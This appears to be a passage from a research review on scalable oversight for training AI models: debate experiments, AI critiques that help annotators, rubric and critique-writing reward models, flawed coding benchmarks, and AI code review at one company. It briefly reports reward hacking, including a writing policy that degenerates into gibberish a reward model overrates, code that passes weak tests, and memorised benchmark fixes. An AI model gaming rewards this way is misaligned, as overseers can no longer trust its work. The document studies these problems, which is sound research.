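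Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a positive result with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology. The statements in one pair differed on whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The judges saw only the arguments, and the debaters had no source text that the judges couldn't see.

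In the debate group, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, judges questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges in each group to begin with a false belief about the topic.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is less impressive. After debate, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) were correct, compared with 39 of 80 after talking to the single adviser. With so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The debate group also had more room to improve.

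Carro and colleagues gave the same pairs of statements to five commercial models, which chose the true one 85–93% of the time without reading any debate. A developer who wanted correct labels would have got much better results by asking one of these models. Supporters of debate can reasonably reply that it is meant for cases in which nobody can trust the model's own answer, but the experiment didn't include such a case, because the models could identify most of the true statements and had no incentive to misreport them.

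Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report a null result in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 judges questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The judges could question a chatbot for as long as they liked but could not consult any outside source. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time, and its direct answer was right on three of every four questions. Half the judges first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

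Judges who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. Overall, accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but judges would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with the chatbot.

The arguments did make people more skeptical. Talking to the chatbot multiplied the odds judges gave its answer by about five, or by about three if they had first read the arguments for both sides. In an exploratory analysis, judges who had read both sides were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The difference between the groups was small partly because the chatbot was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

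Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which someone gave the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced together the right answer from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible strategy, but it would fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

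Jain and colleagues' debate condition also produced a null result, although their judges had far more to look at, including both sets of search results and quotations, and could search the web themselves. Judges were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people working alone. Debate did not cause over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. The two cases together were also twice as long as any other form of help, so people may have stopped reading.

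According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. A debater can then quote a passage that settles the question, and its opponent can't deny that the passage exists. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many judges with a single adviser went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessing claims about COVID-19 also could not read the scientific articles the debaters cited.

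Hidden texts are a reasonable model of some tasks, such as judging a summary of a book one hasn't read, but not of code review, where the annotator usually has the whole program and the difficulty is in understanding it. A debater can quote a line that supposedly contains a bug, but the judge still has to work out whether the bug is real.

### Questions that take research

Recchia and colleagues' second study removed several limitations of the first. They hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question and asked each to research 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each question. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and an argument supporting it. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

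In one case, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed by one word, "klaku" or "krixa", and GPT-4 suggested looking up both. A good critique should contain specific, checkable suggestions like this. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, subject experts thought at least one of its suggestions was likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

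The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first of two waves, the group with suggestions did significantly worse. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were no more accurate than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes.

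An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people talking to a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who asked the chatbot more than once were less likely to be right. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. This kind of mental routing works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

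Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found the same pattern across 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

AI help has worked in some professional tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking court cases in which the defendant never responded. Across 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 points, from about 88% to about 94%, and most checks took 24–34% less time. It supplied citations, similar to the quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers. However, comparing reviewers with and without the assistant doesn't show whether the reviewers added anything to what the assistant could have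 done alone.

Experts can also have the opposite problem of using help too little. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct assessments, so they could often tell the two apart. But they revised only 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct assessment. Because they rarely changed their ratings, they were hard to mislead but gained little from the AI when it was right.

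### One critique for every reader

Showing all annotators the same critique could raise agreement between them without making anyone more accurate. Suppose annotators working alone are right 75% of the time and make independent errors, so two of them agree on 62.5% of items. Now suppose they all read the same critique, which points to the right answer 75% of the time, and each annotator follows it on 60% of items, whether or not it is right.

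| | Alone | With a shared critique |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement between two | 62.5% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority of three | 84% | 78% |

With the critique, individual annotators are no more accurate than before, and their majority vote is less accurate, because its mistakes affect all of them at once. Someone who assumed independent errors would wrongly infer from their 76% agreement that each annotator was right 86% of the time.

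The last round of Jain and colleagues' study shows signs of this effect. Their published totals are enough to calculate people's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences to within about a point.

| Help shown | One person | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 78% |
| Search results and quotations | 76% | 80% |
| Full output with verdict and confidence | 70% | 69% |

Voting improved accuracy by about four points, both for people who worked alone and for people who had all read the same quotations. It did not help people who had all seen the same verdict. Sharing material therefore seems safe as long as each person draws their own conclusion from it. The evidence is limited, since each sentence had fewer than four votes on average and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups.

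A typical critique is closer to the full output than to the quotations, because it claims that something is wrong. Its claims may also be less reliable on difficult material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as the best human review for nearly half the papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did, but those points were less often correct. If every reader of a paper received the same AI review, a false point in it could influence all of them.

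*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial of AI-assisted rating. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique, without a score, of one paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected in 2025. Four researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The original reviewers, who had each read the paper independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

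Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone near the borderline. Only two of the four participants opened the paper itself. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work, although one worried that the critique might be biased.

The trial is too small to show that the critique caused the agreement. Three of the four new raters worked in AI security, so they may have had similar standards anyway, and four ratings of one paper can be close together by chance. There was also no right answer to compare the ratings with. The original reviewers may have disagreed because some missed a serious flaw, which the critique may have pointed out to the new raters, or because they valued different things. Wang and colleagues present the trial as a feasibility test and acknowledge that the shared critique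 may have biased all four raters in the same way.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct shared mistakes. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate, gave their answers and then talked in small groups. They were right 63.0% of the time before the conversation and 62.2% afterwards. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three AI judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Those judges were instructed to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how other panels would perform.

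### The comparison that matters

A convincing experiment for RLHF could start with pairs of programs of which only one is correct, as McAleese and colleagues' test on competition problems did. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to choose between the programs alone, with a critique, or with only evidence such as the output of a test run. The critic model would also choose between the same programs on its own.

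Researchers most often leave out the last measurement, the critic's accuracy on its own. If annotators choose correctly 70% of the time without critiques and 80% with them, the critiques look useful. But if the critic alone chooses correctly 85% of the time, the developer could get better labels by using only the critic. Annotators with critiques need to be more accurate than both unaided annotators and the critic alone, or there must be some other reason to use them, such as the risk that the critic is biased in a way the test doesn't reveal.

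The results should also separate pairs the critic gets right from pairs it gets wrong, because an average can hide over-reliance on the critic. This requires a large test set, since a critic that is right 88% of the time makes only 120 mistakes in 1,000 pairs, and human judgment adds the most on those 120. If the developer plans to combine several annotators' labels, the experiment should also test the combined label. Any rule for sending pairs to people should be tested on a separate set of pairs that wasn't used to choose the rule.

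A good answer key will become harder to obtain as AI raters improve. Jain and colleagues relied on three trained fact-checkers per sentence, and they expect experts who can grade AI raters to become harder to find. Once the AI is more accurate than the people who write the key, some of its correct verdicts will count as errors, and people who disagree with it will look better than they are. Planted errors, such as the bugs used to train CriticGPT, avoid this problem but may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

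## AI critics at work without a person judging each answer

If a critic picks the better answer more often than the people it is meant to help, a developer may reasonably stop asking people to judge each answer. The reward must then come from something else, perhaps an AI rater that applies written rules, a reward model that writes a critique before it scores, or an automatic check such as a set of tests. People still shape the training by writing the rules and tests or by inspecting a sample of the results.

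### From principles to rubrics

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early version of the first approach. A model criticized and revised its own answers using short written principles, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. An AI rater then compared pairs of new answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human preference labels for harmlessness, while people still labeled answers for helpfulness.

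General principles leave a lot to the rater's interpretation. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of specific criteria for one kind of request or even a single prompt. For the question about list C, the criteria might be that the answer mentions Pascal's triangle, that its claims about the loops are true, and that a beginner could follow it.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rubric becomes a reward. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt. An AI rater compares them in pairs and marks each answer out of ten on every criterion, and a program adds up the marks using fixed weights. An answer gains two points for a clear win over another answer and one for a narrow win, and loses the same amounts for clear and narrow defeats.

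Adding up the marks lets polish make up for a serious fault. If a rubric gives equal weight to fluency, format and correctness, an answer with marks of 9, 9 and 3 scores 21 and beats one with marks of 6, 6 and 8, which scores 20.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues give less weight to criteria that the policy's best answers already meet. In their main setting, they multiply each weight by roughly the square of the room left for improvement. If strong answers average 8 out of 10 for fluency and format but only 4 for correctness, the room left is 0.2 for each of the first two and 0.6 for correctness, so correctness counts nine times as much as either. The more correct answer now wins by 84 to 45.

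For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 50.0 to 58.6 with the best fixed weights and to 60.0 with the adjusted ones. Most of the gain therefore came from training on rubrics, not from adjusting the weights. The gain was largest on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge grades the answers (about 20 points), and smallest on GPQA, a set of science questions with an answer key (about 4 points). This may be because rubrics can't teach a model much new science, or because the model had partly learned to write answers that AI judges score highly.

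AI raters also have quirks that people don't share. Jha found that swapping the order of two answers reversed three raters' preferences on 24–45% of items. When Jha changed only the format of the verdict, one rater gave the same verdict on just 47% of items. Developers can deal with the order problem by running every comparison in both orders. The format problem is harder to notice because a developer normally picks one format and keeps it. Both are systematic errors, as is these raters' tendency to agree more often with crowdworkers than with experts.

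### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model turns an answer directly into a number, without writing out any reasoning. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained reward models to write a critique first, in four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, chose the better of two answers to each prompt and wrote a critique of each answer.
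2. A smaller model learned to imitate these critiques.
3. The smaller model wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and these replaced the large model's critiques in the training data.
4. The researchers added a layer that puts out a score. They trained the model to score the preferred answer higher while continuing to write critiques.

The last step uses the familiar Bradley-Terry loss, except that the score now also depends on the critique c:

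loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l) ) ] + λ · (loss for writing critiques)

Ankner and colleagues compared their reward models with score-only ones built from the same base models. They measured each reward model's accuracy on pairs from RewardBench, and how often the answer it picked as the best of 16 beat an answer from another model.

| Difference in percentage points | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
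|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with score-only model | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| Win rate of chosen answers, compared with score-only model | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Win rate without step 3, compared with full method | −3.31 | −1.56 |

The benefit was much smaller when the reward model chose among many answers, which is closer to how it is used in training. Without step 3, the reward model chose worse with critiques than without them. The scoring layer had learned from the large model's critiques, but in use it received the small model's weaker ones.

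A large model, rather than a person, supplied all the labels and critiques in this training set and also judged the final win rates. The win rates therefore show that writing critiques helps a small model reproduce a large model's choices, but not that those choices are right. *SHE* (2025) reports a similarly small advantage in an online shop's search engine, where a reward model that writes critiques scored 77.7 on a combined measure of accuracy, against 77.3 for one that only gives scores.

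A correct verdict is also weak evidence that the critique behind it is sound, because a critic that writes nonsense and then picks one of two answers at random will be right half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to reward good reasons as well as correct verdicts. They had 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which came with critiques written by people. From these critiques, one helper model learned to list the points that a critique of a given pair should cover. Another checked new critiques against the list, counting the points that each critique got right (m), left out (u) or got wrong (e). The score for the critique is

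q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. Omitting the misstated point instead would have raised the score to 0.75. The critic earns this bonus only when its verdict is correct, so it isn't rewarded for plausible reasons that lead to the wrong answer.

Among 12-billion-parameter models, 26% of correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques when the models were trained without the bonus, compared with 17% when they were trained with it. GPT-5.5 assessed the critiques' reliability by comparing them with human ones. Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, and the reward models improved with each increase.

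Li and colleagues then used the reward models to train small policies. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, their method raised the policy's score from 84.8% to 87.1%, while a reward model trained only on verdicts lowered it to 83.7%. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so these differences could be due to chance, but their method also came first on two benchmarks with AI judges.

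This is some of the best evidence so far that better criticism leads to a better policy, since both reward models learned from the same preference labels. However, it may overstate the value of the human critiques, because a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned them into lists of points and may have added some of its own knowledge to the training.

### Critics rewarded for working fixes

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques, but when code comes with tests, a critic can learn from the test results instead. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Chen and colleagues gave a critic a programming problem and another model's attempt at it. The critic wrote several critiques, and the other model revised its program once for each. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training then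 made critiques with above-average rewards more likely. If all the revisions passed or all failed, the critic learned nothing from that problem.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all the programs.

| Critic | Correct programs | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
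| Trained only to imitate good critiques | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Trained on the results of revisions | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Same, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Training by imitation produced a critic that fixed more programs than the untrained critic but also broke more, so there was no overall gain. Training that rewarded results taught the critic to leave correct programs alone. Five rounds of critique from the same critic also raised the share of correct programs from GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5%. The models are old now, and gains were smaller on easier problems. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, a single critique raised the share of correct programs from 30.5% to 33.2%, but the share that ran out of time also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%.

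This reward does not depend on whether a critique is true. The critic could ignore the bug and describe a different algorithm, and it would still receive the full reward if the new program worked. Revised programs resembled the originals less than they did when the model criticized itself, which suggests that the critic did something like this. On JudgeBench, which also covers subjects other than code, the critic chose the better of two answers only 64% of the time. Critiques that help a model write a working program may not help an annotator find the errors in the original.

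*Critique-Coder* (2025) instead rewards the critic when its verdict on a program matches the known result, but a critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For tasks without tests, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes a reward in which an AI judge gives 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The critic's quality is then limited by how well the judge compares the two versions.

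### When the tests are wrong

Tests check answers against fixed criteria instead of relying on opinion, but someone has to write them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each gives a model a problem description and the project's code, and hidden tests determine whether the model's fix works. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

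OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task is to make a diagramming tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation` that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra requirements. For example, one task description is about a missing solution to an equation, but the tests also check fixes for two other problems.

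A policy trained on such tasks would get no reward for many correct fixes, but it could get one by reproducing original code it had memorized. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not. The parameter appeared in the project's later release notes.

Tests that accept bad code are a greater danger in training, because they reward it. OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find many such tests, since it covered only tasks on which o3 often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents and engineers then examined these in parallel. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings.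 The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

Engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. No answer key exists to show who was right, but the two reviews differed most on the flaw that matters most for training. The true number of broken tasks may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. These figures come from OpenAI, which competes on the benchmarks, but the examples it published are from open-source projects, so outsiders can check them.

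Even a good set of tests covers only the behavior someone thought to test. The "/safedir" function would pass until someone tested a directory with a similar name. Tests also can't easily show that a program duplicates code elsewhere in the project or is hard to read. Wen and colleagues' policy learned to pass simple tests with tangled code. Developers who want secure, well-designed and readable code also need a person or an AI rater to judge it.

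### Code review at one company

AI critics already review code outside training. OpenAI built its successor to CriticGPT for this purpose, and other companies use AI bots to review their engineers' changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

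| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. If the early percentages also apply to early 2025, people were commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold. Individual reviewers still wrote roughly three reviews with comments a month and approved twice as many changes without comment.

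The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole or a poor design can go unnoticed for years, especially when fewer people have read the code.

The company supplied the records, including its own labels for AI-written code, but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

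The study measured who reviewed the code, not how often the AI's comments were correct or how many bugs it missed. Developers of such tools can count how often programmers act on a comment, but that is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy. Programmers may accept an incorrect comment, as OpenAI's contractors sometimes did, or ignore a correct one because they are busy.

### Blind spots that models share

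The main objection to removing people from individual judgments is that the critic and the policy may miss the same errors. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs. Sixty are correct, 30 have a bug that the critic catches, and 10 have a bug that it misses. If training leaves only the kinds of program that the critic approves, 86% of new programs will be correct, up from 60%, but the critic will also approve the 14% that are wrong. Adding a second critic that catches half the hidden bugs would cut this to about 8%, while adding a copy of the first would change nothing. Further training could even make the hidden bugs more common, as with annotators who like polish.

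Training can also produce bad answers that no ordinary writer would. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a policy that trained on creative writing with a score-only reward model and lapsed into largely unreadable gibberish. Like the reward model, the automatically scored benchmark WritingBench badly overrated this policy. It gave the policy 8.87, and gave 8.29 to a readable policy trained with a critique-writing reward model. The researchers' own evaluation model scored the readable policy higher on their test set, by 3.84 to 2.83.

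Evidence on less obvious shared errors is mostly indirect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of 45 scientists, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. A shared criticism may be right, but the overlap means a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would, and it suggests that AI reviewers may also overlook the same things.

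Agreement between models can also grow faster than their accuracy. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave groups of three models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that human experts had already labeled. When the models disagreed, they read one another's reasoning and labeled the item again. After two rounds they agreed almost perfectly and were more accurate, but they still got some items wrong that at least one of them had labeled correctly at the start. On other items, all three were wrong from the start, so the discussion contained no correct answer for them to adopt. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Neither study measured how often a policy and its critic miss the same bug, which is the figure developers most need.

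One response is to use a different or stronger critic. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, though the raters that sided with crowdworkers in Jha's study came from two companies. A company can use a stronger critic for a small policy but not for its best model. In that case, it can still give the critic more time and better tools than the policy had when it wrote the code.

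Running the code helps most when the critic writes a test for the bug it reports. For example, a critic that flags the "/safedir" function could supply the path "/safedir_private/salaries.txt", and a program could check whether the function opens that file. This would remove many hallucinated bugs, but it wouldn't reveal bugs the critic missed.

Human audits can reveal such bugs, and developers can afford to audit a sample. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen answers that the critic approved and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contain an error the experts would notice. If the experts catch only one error in three, the limit rises to about 3%. Developers could estimate the experts' catch rate by planting known bugs in the sample. At the earlier price for a full day's review, the audit would cost $600,000, compared with $66 million for reviewing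 everything. The sample has to be random so that it includes answers on which the critic was confident.

### Work that remains for experts

When people no longer judge each answer, their remaining decisions matter more, because a rubric that omits security affects every label, while an annotator who forgets it affects only a few. Models can also draft these rules. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, that produces its own scoring principles. A subject expert still has to check whether those principles leave out anything important. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a few thousand expert critiques can improve how a model judges many other answers.

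Experts are also useful for checking automated tests. Establishing how many of SWE-bench's tests were faulty took several engineers per task, even though experts had already screened one of the two sets. OpenAI's agents made the later audit easier by running tests and gathering evidence. The engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the automated analysis, which reduced the risk that they would repeat its mistakes.

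Experts have no correct answer to supply on contested items. An AI rater that follows a rubric will label such items the same way every time, even when users are divided. Human labels would have shown that division, so a developer who replaces them needs another way to find out what users want, such as asking a varied group of users before writing the rubric.
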